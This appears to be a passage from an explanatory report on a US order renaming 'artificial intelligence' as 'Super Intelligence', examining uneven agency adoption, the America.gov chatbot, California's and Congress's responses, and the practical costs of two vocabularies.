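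The Energy Department's announcement of new awards under the Genesis Mission, the science program featured on SI.gov, is a weaker example. The department wrote that the awards would "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. The research teams probably chose those names in their applications, perhaps before the order. Some would also be hard to change. AXIS, for example, stands for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", so the acronym would no longer match if the department replaced "AI" with "SI".

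The new term is also in the name of the Super Intelligence Task Force, which Giella mentions as the source of new guidance for companies on complying with the law. According to the article, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, but it appears as a Justice Department task force in the web address of the linked press release.

These findings show that agencies edited some pages incompletely, as the White House did with AI.gov. "Confusion" is a strong word for this, because the findings include no evidence that officials or readers misunderstood anything.

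The findings also can't show how common mixed wording is, because Giella chose the pages and doesn't say how many were checked. A reporter writing about inconsistency will naturally look for pages that have it, which makes compliance seem worse than it is. But agencies are most likely to update prominent pages and recent announcements, so looking mainly at those makes compliance seem better. It's unclear whether these biases cancel out. Three or four examples prove that mixed wording exists at large departments, but the White House says there are 29,000 federal websites.

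A random sample would allow an estimate of how many federal pages adopted the new term. For example, if a researcher drew 200 pages at random from a list of all federal pages that contained "artificial intelligence" on 28 September, and found in December that 150 had switched, the estimate for the whole government would be about 75%, give or take six percentage points. The researcher would first have to remove old documents, names fixed by law and titles of earlier orders, because the renaming order does not apply to them. Otherwise, the six Energy Department projects would count as violations when they probably aren't.

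### How unusual SI.gov is

The known cases differ in how far each agency went.

| Agency or site | Wording | Name of a body or program | Web address |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI.gov, now SI.gov | New on the front page | Education task force, student competition | New domain |
| whitehouse.gov | Mixed on 4 December | No known change | No known change |
| NIST | New on the topic page and in the menu | No known change | New ending |
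| ORISE, which runs the competition's pages | New | Student competition | New ending |
| State Department | New by order of the cable, mixed on the Pax Silica page | Official titles | No known change |
| Defense Department | Unknown | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | No known change |
| Energy Department | Mixed in the awards announcement | No known change | No known change |

In its wording, SI.gov is fairly typical, and the relabeled AI.gov had the same kind of leftovers as the Pax Silica page.

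SI.gov differs from the other sites because it has a new domain, and a new .gov domain needs a formal request and approval. NIST also changed a page's address, but that took much less effort and may not have been a separate decision. NIST's website runs on Drupal, a publishing system that many organizations set up to build a page's address from its title. If NIST did the same, the address could have changed automatically when someone edited the title.

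Few other agencies had a domain built on the old abbreviation. The best comparisons are USAi.gov, where GSA offers its AI tools to other agencies, and ai.mil, the long-standing address of the Pentagon office that has now changed its name. No report of a new address for either has been found. If both addresses are still in use, that would support the view that the order doesn't cover domains. The Pentagon's would be the stronger evidence, because officials would have renamed the office but kept its address.

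### America.gov is a different site

A few hours before it published the renaming order, the White House launched another website, America.gov, which uses AI to answer questions about government services. SI.gov, by contrast, presents the administration's policy on AI. The two sites are easy to confuse. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) describes America.gov in terms that would also have fitted AI.gov.

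America.gov opens with a chat box, which SI.gov lacks. Without an account, visitors can ask how to replace a Social Security card, register to vote, buy a national park pass or compare Medicare plans, and the site returns an AI-generated answer with links to official sources. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and GSA operates it. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, has said it runs on the models Grok and Gemini. The White House plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027.

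America.gov also has a different legal basis from SI.gov. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov. Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* confirms that this order is separate from the one on terminology. No known order mentions SI.gov.

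America.gov adopted the new term, apparently before AI.gov had fully done so. When an Axios reporter asked the chatbot about AI on or before 8 October, it answered that the executive branch uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", "not the older term you used". It did not repeat the old term, an almost literal application of the order's clause that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" it.

A chatbot's wording is easier to change than a website's, because the operator can presumably do it with one instruction, while staff have to edit web pages individually. The operators of America.gov have changed its answers before. At launch the chatbot said that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and later it began declining some political questions. Its correction about "SI" is therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but doesn't show much about the government pages it draws on and links to,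 some of which may well still use "AI".

### California and Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded with his own order on 30 September, the day after the signing. Giella quotes it as keeping "artificial intelligence" in use at all state agencies "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", and writes that this directly contradicts Trump's order. The two orders require different terms but do not conflict legally, because each binds only its own government's agencies. A state office that receives federal money may have to deal with both terms.

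Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted on 1 December that Congress would not adopt the new term either. He "guaranteed" that from the following year it would use "SI" only for a leading model that meets or comes near "the high bar of super intelligence".

Lieu can't guarantee how all 535 members of Congress will speak, and some of Trump's allies will probably use his term. Lieu's prediction is more likely to hold for legislation, since replacing "artificial intelligence" in existing statutes would take a majority in both chambers. His exception is close to one of Kratsios's options, a narrow definition that covers only the most capable systems. A proposal like that might meet less resistance than simply replacing the words.

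Trump defended the name again on 4 December, saying "It's not artificial, it's super" and calling it "a much more accurate term". He also conceded that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Terrill reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, a milder objection than that it already means something else.

### The cost of two vocabularies

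Lawyers who advise companies, and who don't campaign against the name, give the most specific warnings about practical problems. Dickey expects organizations to see "SI" in material from federal agencies while "AI" remains in statutes, state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires. Dickey sees the difficulty as managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all. Wiley Rein adds that the terms used in international industry standards and companies' own compliance programs could also diverge from federal usage.

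Wiley Rein expects the new term to appear in federal solicitations and procurement documents. This could confuse vendors. Suppose a company sells nurse-scheduling software to the Department of Veterans Affairs and to public hospitals in California, and has to state whether the product uses AI on the state's form and whether it uses SI on the federal form. Under the renaming order's definition, these are the same question, and the answer to both is yes. But a sales manager who knows "superintelligence" from the news would reasonably answer no on the federal form, and the company would have given an agency false information.

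A short definition on the form would prevent the mistake. The order contains one that refers to artificial intelligence by name, but its clause about not acknowledging the old term could make cautious officials reluctant to print such a definition.

Information also becomes harder to find. In NIST's alphabetical list of topics, the subject has moved from near the top, under "Artificial intelligence", to near the bottom, between "Standards" and "Transportation". A company searching for "AI" could miss the task force's compliance guidance, and a researcher who wants every federal grant in the field now has to search for both terms and remove the duplicates. The abbreviation is especially confusing at NIST, where "SI" has long meant the International System of Units. NIST avoids the problem on its topic page by writing the term out.

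Standards are probably the most serious concern, because they work only if everyone uses the same terms. NIST develops voluntary AI guidelines with companies and other outside groups, and the order doesn't bind those groups. If NIST writes "SI" in its next framework and international bodies continue to write "AI", a company that follows both will need a table matching the terms. This is a small burden as long as the definitions are identical. It would grow if Congress or an agency later gave "SI" a narrower meaning, because older federal documents would then use the same term for a wider range of systems.

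The same ambiguity could affect the debate in Congress. In the week of Lieu's prediction, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a ban on superintelligence, by which he meant systems that people might not be able to control. The executive branch's definition also covers spam filters, so a bill that used it would ban them too.

The administration doesn't seem to have answered these practical objections. It defends the name by citing accuracy and the promise of the technology. The order does limit the disruption, though, by keeping the existing definition and leaving contracts, grants and regulations unchanged. If Congress accepted new wording for the federal statutes, they would match the agencies' websites again, but California's rules and the international standards would still use "AI".
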